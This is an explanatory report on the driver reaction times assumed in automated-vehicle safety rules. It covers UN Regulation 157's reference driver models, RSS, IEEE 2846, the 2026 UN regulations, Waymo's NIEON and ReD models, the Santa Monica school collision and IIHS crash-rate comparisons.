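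Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book while the car drove at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane. When asked to take over, they had to brake and move right into slower traffic. The model detected more of the dangerous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. The participants were 23 years old on average, came from one university and all faced the same kind of roadworks, so the model still needs testing on other drivers and situations. It also needs some data from the person's driving before it can adapt, and collecting that data takes up part of the time available for the takeover.

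Helping the driver after the takeover may matter as much as improving the takeover request. Wang and Zhou recommend that cars keep checking the distance to the vehicle ahead while the driver's braking builds up, and add braking if the driver's is too weak. Similarly, Regulation 157 forbids a car to switch off its automatic emergency braking when the driver takes over.

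## Which reaction times do safety rules assume?

Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for handling sudden hazards, but doesn't require it to avoid every collision. Nobody could brake in time if another vehicle swerved in a few metres ahead. The car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex gives two computer models of such a driver, called reference driver models, as guidance on what that driver could achieve.

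An engineer simulates a traffic situation with one of these models controlling the car. If the simulated car avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. The model's reaction time therefore affects which crashes an approved car may have. Both models can only brake, and they cover three motorway situations: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead leaving the lane and revealing a slower one, and a vehicle ahead braking.

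### A driver who needs 1.15 seconds

When another vehicle cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. **Normal drift:** The simulated driver ignores the other vehicle while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its own lane.
2. **Perceiving the risk:** Once the vehicle leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. **Braking delay:** The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
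4. **Urgency check:** The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and otherwise waits until it is.
5. **Braking:** The deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds and stays there.

The reaction time is 1.15 seconds if the situation is already urgent, which is within the 1.0 to 1.5 seconds that experiments support as an average for an unexpected hazard in good visibility. The gradual build-up of braking has about the same effect as another 0.3 seconds of delay.

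When a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h cuts in front of the simulated driver, who is travelling at 110 km/h, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres during the driver's reaction and by another 7 metres while the driver brakes to 80 km/h. If the other vehicle leaves its drift zone less than about 17 metres ahead, the simulated driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable. With a reaction time half a second shorter, the limit would be about 12 metres, and an automated car would have to avoid some crashes that now count as unpreventable.

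The model counts reaction time from when the other vehicle reaches a certain position, regardless of how fast that vehicle is moving sideways. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a vehicle 1.8 metres wide moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second is only 10 centimetres over the line when the simulated driver starts to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over the line, with most of its width in the driver's path.

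As first adopted, Regulation 157 also sets a limit for the automated system without using a simulated driver. The car must avoid the collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle has intruded into the lane, is more than:

v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the closing speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for the system's delay. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the system has about 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement to full braking. That is close to the simulated human's 1.15 seconds, and only about 0.2 seconds more than the slow-case system latency of 0.85 seconds in the earlier budget, which excludes brake response time.

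### Where the values came from

The regulation does not explain why it uses these values for the first model, according to *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025), which refers readers to a 2022 safety framework from JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association. The regulation has only brief notes, which cite Japanese research for the drift zone and the 0.4 seconds, and experiments in Japan and the United States for the braking. For the 0.75 seconds, the longer part of the reaction time, the note mentions only common data in Japan.

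A reaction time of 1.15 seconds is near the short end of what experiments support, but the model starts counting only when the other vehicle leaves the drift zone. A vehicle moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second takes 0.75 seconds to do so, and the simulated driver therefore brakes 1.9 seconds after the movement began. At 1.5 metres per second, the driver brakes after 1.4 seconds. Whether the simulated driver is quick or slow therefore depends as much on the 0.375 metres the vehicle must cross to leave the drift zone as on the two reaction times.

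### A driver who slows down early

Careful drivers often slow gently before a situation becomes an emergency. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, objected that the original models in Regulation 157, which either did nothing or braked fully, left this out. Mattas and colleagues proposed a model based on fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a degree between 0 and 1, and a later amendment added it to the regulation.

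The fuzzy model first predicts whether the other vehicle will move into the car's path and whether the two could then come too close. If so, it calculates two measures. The proactive measure shows how far the car is from driving defensively, and braking rises in proportion to it, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². When a collision is imminent, the critical measure rises above zero and braking can reach 6 m/s².

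For the proactive measure, the model compares the actual gap with two distances, both of which include a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The longer is the gap at which comfortable braking would be enough if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and the shorter is the gap at which the car would need its full 6 m/s². With the car at 110 km/h and the other vehicle at 80 km/h, the distances are roughly 105 and 65 metres. At a gap of 85 metres, halfway between them, the measure is about 0.5 and the simulated driver brakes at about 2 m/s². At the same speeds, the first model does not brake until the gap is under 17 metres.

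Mattas and colleagues compared four models using real traffic data and found that the fuzzy model best separated preventable situations from unpreventable ones. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations, so including it makes the standard stricter. However, the data came from drone recordings of ordinary motorway driving, which contain few emergencies. Olleja and colleagues also point out that the fuzzy model often reacted to vehicles that never left their own lane.

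### Testing both models on 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues therefore tested the two models on real emergencies. They started with 685 cut-ins from SHRP 2, the US study of instrumented cars. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 with usable data and kept 51. It left out events in slow traffic, on sharper curves or with little danger, and those in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 because the other vehicle was hard to see or the start of the driver's braking was unclear, which left 38 near-crashes.

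They reconstructed the other vehicle's path by marking its outline in the video. To remove the human driver's response, they found the moment when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s² and kept its speed constant from then on. They then reran each event with each model controlling the brakes and the other vehicle following its original path. When they ran the events with no braking, 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

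| | Human drivers | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human driver | | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human driver | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other vehicle still fully in its own lane when braking began | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three of the 24 events in which doing nothing would have led to a crash. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, which is when timing the response using only position and a fixed delay does the most harm. The four events in which the model never braked did not end in a collision. In three of them, the other vehicle sped up, so the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds. In the fourth, the car was already overtaking when the model detected the cut-in.

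The fuzzy model reacted more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events. In one, it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, while the fuzzy model may be too careful.

### How far can the comparison be trusted?

The selection of events affects the two findings differently. All 38 events were near-crashes, so the sample could not include a human driver who crashed, and a model could only match the human drivers or do worse. This probably matters little, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so excluding them can have removed few slow drivers.

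Like the earlier SHRP 2 studies, the sample also leaves out drivers who eased off early, so it probably makes careful drivers seem to respond later than they do. This strengthens the finding that the first model brakes too late but weakens the finding that the fuzzy model brakes too early.

Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of US licence holders. Olleja and colleagues note that inexperienced drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly, which would again make people's reactions look late. But the study left out distracted drivers, which is appropriate for a standard based on a careful driver but means the results don't describe drivers in general.

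The definition of braking may explain part of the half-second. A driver who only lifts a foot from the accelerator can slow the car at 0.2 m/s², and the study counts this as the start of the response. The first model goes straight to hard braking. However, this difference is unlikely to explain the three crashes.

The study covers only cut-ins, so it can't show how the models perform when the vehicle ahead brakes or changes lanes and reveals a slower one.

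An error in either direction matters because the models help define what an automated car must be able to do. If the simulated driver reacts too slowly, a regulator could approve a car that crashes where attentive people would not.

A simulated driver who is too cautious creates a different problem, because the regulation would then require the automated car to do better than a careful person. Suppose a vehicle drifts slightly towards the automated car's lane, drifts back, and then suddenly cuts in two seconds later. The fuzzy model slows down at the first drift, so it avoids the collision. A careful person would probably ignore the drift and might crash.

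A stricter standard could prevent some crashes, but a manufacturer might meet it by making the car brake whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifts. Such braking would annoy passengers and could surprise the drivers behind.

Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other vehicle's sideways speed, to both models and testing them on crashes as well as near-crashes. They also suggest considering Waymo's reference driver model, which measures reaction time from the first surprising evidence. They leave open whether regulations should contain such models.

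### A formula that leaves the reaction time open

Another approach is to define a safe distance and let the user of the formula choose the reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

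d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and ρ is its response time. The formula assumes the worst at each step:

1. The vehicle in front, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the user considers reasonable.
2. During the response time, the car behind not only fails to brake but accelerates at a.
3. The car behind then brakes at b, the least braking it promises to apply.

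If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Pek and Althoff use the same formula, without the acceleration, to check the end of a plan.

The table shows the safe distance when both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, the one behind may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s².

| Response time | Car behind brakes at 4 m/s² | Car behind brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 69 m | 18 m |
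| 1.0 s | 91 m | 36 m |
| 1.5 s | 114 m | 55 m |

With braking at 4 m/s², an extra second of response time adds 45 metres. A car at a steady 100 km/h covers only 28 metres in a second. The other 17 metres are needed because the car speeds up during its response and must then brake gently from a higher speed.

The braking assumption affects the required distance even more than the response time does. Assuming that a car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 shortens the distance by 51 metres at a response time of 0.5 seconds, while cutting the response time from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds shortens it by 45 metres. A developer can therefore make a short distance look safe by choosing an optimistic value for either.

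The RSS proposal calls for regulators to set the values, and notes that an automated car could use a shorter response time than a person because it usually reacts faster. But the guarantee holds only if the car never takes longer than ρ to respond, so ρ has to be the car's worst-case latency. In the earlier budget, the system latency averaged 0.47 seconds and reached 0.85 seconds in the slow case. With braking at 4 m/s², those values give safe distances of 68 and 85 metres, so a car that used its average latency would be 17 metres too close in the slow case.

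RSS also defines a safe sideways distance and includes rules for right of way and for places where the car's view is blocked. If every vehicle follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits, no collisions occur. The rules also determine which vehicle was responsible if one breaks them.

### Objections to RSS

To use the formula, the car must have accurate figures for how hard each vehicle can brake on the road in question. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that slopes, curves and poor grip all change how hard a vehicle can brake. For example, a 5% downhill slope weakens the braking of both vehicles by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the safe distance for a response time of 0.5 seconds from 69 to 81 metres.

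Allowing for every such case at once would make the distances impractically long. Even 69 metres is more than the 56 metres that the common two-second rule gives at 100 km/h. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a gap that long, and the car then has to drop back.

Mattas and colleagues criticize RSS, like the regulation's first models, for not representing a driver who eases off before the formula requires braking. A car following RSS may still ease off early, so the criticism matters mainly when an engineer uses RSS to model which crashes a careful driver could have avoided. Such a driver would often have slowed down before the distance became unsafe.

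The guarantee also depends on the sensors. If the software estimates that the vehicle in front is 10 metres farther away than it is, the car will follow 10 metres too close while appearing to meet the formula.

### IEEE 2846: a list without values

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. Intel, which owned Mobileye, had offered RSS as a starting point, but the standard does not require any particular formula. For common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a crossing with a blocked view, it lists what a developer must assume about other road users. The list includes how hard they might brake or accelerate, how fast they might move sideways, and how long they might take to respond.

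The response time in this list is that of other people, and it affects how the automated car may drive. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h with another vehicle one second behind it, and both can brake at 7 m/s². If the developer assumes that the driver behind responds within 1.0 second, the car can brake at the full 7 m/s². If the developer assumes 1.5 seconds, the car must limit its braking to about 5.6 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind.

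The standard requires developers to consider these quantities but doesn't fix their values. This is reasonable because driving habits, speed limits and weather differ between countries, and a single number could be wrong almost everywhere. However, two companies can both conform while one assumes 1.0 second and the other 1.5. Experiments support a wide range of choices because average braking times depend so much on the event. The standard makes assumptions easier to compare, but someone else still has to judge whether they are safe.

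### The new UN regulations

The UN's vehicle forum took a similar approach when it adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It passed matching requirements under two treaties, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

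*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. It must also monitor the vehicles after they go on sale and report safety problems.

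The rules rely on this evidence more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, also found no single performance figure that every vehicle must meet.

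UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) accompanies the rules and is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply them consistently. The latest version is dated 13 November. UNECE's summary mentions driving in normal, critical and failure situations, test methods and safety cases, but no reaction time.

The guidance has to explain what "competent and careful" means in practice. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposed wording, which treats the human driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply this concept and take account of differences between countries. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, use an approach based on behaviour, which presumably means judging how well the vehicle itself drives, or combine the two. The proposed wording favours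 none of these approaches.

Under that wording, one manufacturer could compare its car with the 1.15-second driver and another with the fuzzy model, although the two differ by more than a second in a typical near-crash. Each would have to justify its choice to the approval authority. The proposed wording also calls for manufacturers to select, process and interpret human-driver data appropriately, and the difficulties with the 38 near-crashes show how much the results depend on these steps.

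### Is a general concept enough?

In comments on the draft, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported the comparison with a human driver as a starting point but called it "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". It argued that manufacturers need such criteria to certify their vehicles and regulators need them to investigate. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough.

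Regulation 157 gives some support to both sides. Anyone can run its first model and get the same answer, which allowed Olleja and colleagues to show that the model brakes too late. A general concept is harder to test. But the model's late braking also shows the risk of writing a number into a regulation before anyone has checked it against real emergencies. A manufacturer can change its own model more quickly, provided that someone outside the company examines it.

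In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to others on the road as well as a human driver would. Such a test could include a maximum reaction time, but it would also need to fix the size and visibility of the hazard for the results to be comparable.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely, since every member that took part in the June vote supported the rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to take effect about a month after the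 vote, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible.

The guidance will take longer. The forum received it as an informal document in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities may therefore have to apply the regulation for the first weeks without agreed guidance on the human standard.

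The global regulation binds drivers and manufacturers only where a country adopts it into national law. Each country that has joined the 1998 treaty is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline by explaining why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is updating its own voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. China has based its national rules on the draft regulation but added more detailed requirements.

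Governments have also set up workshops where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the new rules and propose changes. The first took place in October 2026. If countries come to expect a particular reaction time or reference driver, these workshops are a likely place for them to agree on one.

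## Is reacting like a good human driver safe enough?

The new UN rules compare an automated vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. In an emergency, that could mean braking no later than an attentive person would. The best argument for this standard is that people already apply it to each other. They seldom blame a sober, watchful driver who had no time to stop, and other road users already live with the risk that such drivers pose.

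Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with a simulated driver who is never tired, drunk or distracted, and aims for them to do at least as well. All real drivers look away sometimes, so a car that meets this standard should avoid many of the crashes people have.

A stricter view is that a car should react as fast as its technology allows. On this view, if the car could have saved someone, it is no excuse that a human driver would have failed too. Zoox, another robotaxi company, implicitly appealed to this standard after one of its cars hit an opening car door in January 2026. According to Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Zoox said its car had identified the door and tried to avoid it, but "contact was unavoidable". However, reacting as fast as possible means braking at the first uncertain detection, which causes false alarms.

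Others think reaction time is the wrong test. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, wants automated vehicles "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", Smart Cities Dive reports. A crash record reflects everything a car does, including things nobody thought to test. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also wants to know how carefully the car was driving before the hazard appeared, because once it appears, it may be too late for any reaction to prevent a crash.

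### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo calls its simulated driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time comes from the surprise-based method described earlier, and a second model then simulates the braking or swerving. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* says no such driver exists in the human population, because nobody stays attentive all the time.

Waymo uses NIEON to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. Staff stage and record dangerous situations on a closed track, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd. Engineers then change the positions and speeds in simulation to make the situations more urgent. Other scenarios come from police records, dashcam videos and Waymo's own driving. Waymo reports that its system "collectively" does at least as well as NIEON, so it could still do worse in some scenarios.

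### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's system with NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. Waymo's system first drove the vehicle that had to respond to another road user's sudden mistake. It got into a conflict in 16 cases, which the researchers reran with NIEON driving.

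| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. Injury risk fell to 7% of its original level with Waymo's system and to 16% with NIEON, so the two differ more in injury risk than in number of collisions.

The sample is small and comes entirely from one area. Waymo's system did at least as well as NIEON in every case, so it must have prevented the same ten collisions as NIEON and two more. If two equally good drivers differed in only two cases, one of them would do better in both half the time by chance. Waymo also tested its own system against its own model of a human. It first released the results in 2022, so they describe older software than its cars use today.

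The test covers only what happens once a conflict has begun. Scanlon and colleagues gave NIEON the same behaviour before each conflict as Waymo's car. This isolates the emergency response, but it also means that NIEON can never be more cautious before a conflict than the car it is compared with. In an earlier study of the fatal Chandler crashes, Waymo's system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable ones through anticipation, without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let an oncoming car turn.

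### A model that also chooses how to escape

A model of reaction time predicts when a driver will act, but not whether the driver will brake or swerve, or change plan halfway. Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed a model that does all of this, called ReD, for "Reference Driver". *Nature Communications* published the research in 2026. In the version that Schumann and colleagues describe, the simulated driver repeats these steps:

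1. **Update beliefs:** The driver estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from looming, so the estimate is less certain at long range.
2. **Predict:** The driver imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that follow the rules, such as staying in lane. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver also takes further violations seriously.
3. **Accumulate surprise:** The driver keeps the current plan while adding up the evidence that it will end badly.
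4. **Choose a new plan:** When the total reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of ways to brake, accelerate and steer. The best one avoids a collision or softens it, with as little harsh braking or leaving the lane as possible.

The simulated driver can go through this cycle several times in one emergency. For example, when an oncoming car enters the lane, the driver may first brake and then swerve once it is clear which side will be free.

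Schumann and colleagues also compared the model's manoeuvres and crashes with those of people in simulators. When an oncoming car cut across the lane at a steep or very shallow angle, most people steered around it, and so did the model. At a medium angle, most of the 21 or 22 people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

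They also removed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. Without the build-up of surprise, the simulated driver reacted faster and avoided every collision with a car that turned into its path without stopping, a situation in which the full model and real people often crashed. But it usually crashed when an oncoming car drifted only partly into its lane, because it braked to a standstill before it was clear which way to steer and then could not swerve. A fast reaction can do harm if it commits the car to the wrong manoeuvre. An automated car can avoid this by reacting early in a way that leaves other manoeuvres possible.

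ReD needs no human annotators, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, but the company has released the code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model.

A model of human drivers can be realistic without being a good safety standard. If most drivers crash when an oncoming car enters the lane at a medium angle, an automated car that also crashes there would match them, but someone would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

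Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. ReD builds on a model of how drivers adapt to uncertainty, such as when something blocks their view, from *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024). But Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people only in emergencies, each involving one other vehicle. They note that ReD still needs a way to represent how drivers perceive sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

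### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane during the morning drop-off. The girl got out of the last vehicle and moved quickly between it and the large SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

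Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

The estimate comes from what Waymo calls its peer-reviewed model, but the company did not name the model or give its inputs in its statement. The Robot Report pointed out that the figure is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

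As a rough estimate from the speeds, if both drivers braked at 7 m/s², the attentive human started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the computer. If the computer began braking 0.4 seconds after the girl came into view, the human would have needed 0.7 seconds, and she was about 6.7 metres away when she appeared. Under these assumptions, Waymo's attentive human is fast. Green's surprised driver, who needs 1.5 seconds, would have hit her at the full 17 mph, because the car would have reached her in 0.9 seconds without braking.

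The estimate also seems to assume that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. This is how NIEON works, but critics dispute the assumption. The table shows how the result changes at lower speeds, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Speed when the girl appears | Starts braking after | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.4 s (computer) | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 s (attentive human) | 14 mph |
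| 15 mph | 0.4 s | stops 0.8 m short |
| 15 mph | 0.7 s | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | 0.7 s | stops just short |

A human driving at 13 mph would therefore have avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly. At 15 mph, the computer would have stopped in time too. This holds for any assumed delay or braking rate, because stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph. A slower car would also have given the girl more time to get clear. She came from the car's left and had almost crossed its full width when it hit her.

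### Should the car have slowed down earlier?

Koopman writes that a child stepping out between vehicles is a normal event at school drop-off, and that the right comparison is with a careful driver who adjusts to the visible risks. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop or taken a different route.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the same question: whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given the children nearby and the time of day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles among the warning signs. The NTSB's later account describes a queue at a stop sign instead of double-parked vehicles. Parents might let children out of either, but a driver may not take a queue as a warning because it is such an ordinary sight.

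The speed limit supports both sides. The car was 8 mph below the 25 mph limit that applied where it hit the girl. But the school's 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier, which the car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, and children getting out of cars are still a danger just past the zone. In the car's favour, it did not speed up to the new limit.

Opinion in Santa Monica is also divided. Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets considers distracted and speeding drivers the most persistent threat to children, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. She said some parents value Waymo's consistent speeds and faster reactions. But the Teamsters union, which also objects to the loss of drivers' jobs, called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

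The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and requested video of the incident. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but omits Waymo's answers. The available facts support Waymo's claim that its car braked sooner than a person would have, but they do not show that the car's speed was appropriate.

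### Can quick reactions make up for poor anticipation?

A faster reaction and a lower speed can substitute for each other to some extent, because both shorten the distance a car travels before it stops. In the Santa Monica example, an attentive human approaching at 14 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the automated car did after approaching at 17 mph. The computer's 0.3-second faster reaction therefore offset about 3 mph of extra approach speed.

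Slowing down can help much more. In the opening example, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h if the car was initially travelling at 50 km/h, but at only 9 km/h if it was travelling at 40 km/h.

Quick reactions matter most where nobody can reasonably drive slowly enough to stop in time. To be able to stop for anyone who steps out 5 metres ahead, a computer must stay within the earlier limit of 20 km/h, and a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react must stay within about 10 km/h. Few drivers would go that slowly on an ordinary street, so a faster reaction may be the only protection for a child who runs out without warning.

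Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older ones have much better safety records. This suggests that judgement can outweigh reflexes, although the two groups also differ in experience, willingness to take risks, and when and where they drive.

A system that is cautious in one situation also may not be cautious in another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tested Autoware, open-source driving software, in simulation at the University of Michigan. The software overreacted in 81% of cases where another vehicle cut in. At marked crosswalks it never hit anyone, and it often waited several seconds after the person had crossed. When people crossed outside marked crosswalks, it hit them in 79% of cases. Autoware is less capable than commercial systems such as Waymo's, but the results show why tests must cover both ordinary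 caution and emergencies.

Some failures have nothing to do with reaction time. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A car that drives past a stopped school bus breaks a rule meant to protect children before any of them steps into the road.

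### Does sudden braking endanger the drivers behind?

A driver following close behind limits how hard a car can safely brake, as the IEEE 2846 example showed. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, both can brake at 7 m/s², and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car in front can safely brake at no more than about 4.7 m/s².

Suppose an obstacle is 2.5 seconds ahead of the first car. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop in time by braking at 3.2 m/s², so the driver behind can stop too. A person who reacts in 1.5 seconds has to brake at 6.9 m/s², and the driver behind runs into them. A fast reaction can therefore make rear-end collisions less likely if the car uses the extra time to brake more gently, but it makes them more likely if the car brakes hard for something harmless.

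The 16-conflict test cannot show which effect is stronger in Waymo's cars, because it left out crashes in which the responding car was hit from behind. Real crashes provide some evidence. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones.

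That result comes from only 13 crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Being hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers'. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes of other kinds, so the larger share doesn't show that they are hit from behind more often.

The data also do not show how often sudden braking caused rear-end crashes. Across all types of crash, 28 of the 64 Waymo cars were already stationary. If a car braked for a pedestrian and another vehicle then hit it, the study counted this as an ordinary rear-end crash. There is no sign that Waymo's braking has made rear-end crashes more common overall, but improvements elsewhere could hide a small increase caused by braking for false alarms.

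### What crash rates can and cannot show

Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. They read the description of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
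|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Hitting a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths than human drivers, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in their sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo itself found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

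The roads may also explain part of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study could not adjust for this because nobody publishes the miles driven at each limit.

These rates don't show how much reaction time contributed. A car that never hits the vehicle ahead may react quickly, or it may keep a longer distance. Single-vehicle crashes seldom depend on a quick response to another driver, so the 85% reduction probably comes more from steady, sober driving than from fast reactions.

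The rates also don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive person, because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a vehicle safe. The NIEON comparison is closer to a comparison with an attentive person, but it covers only simulated emergencies.

There is still too little data on the rarest and most serious crashes. The study includes only one pedestrian crash, which is too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are safer around people on foot. The cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. The Santa Monica collision happened after the study period. A fleet could also drive too fast past schools and still have an excellent overall record, because those streets make up only a small share of its miles.
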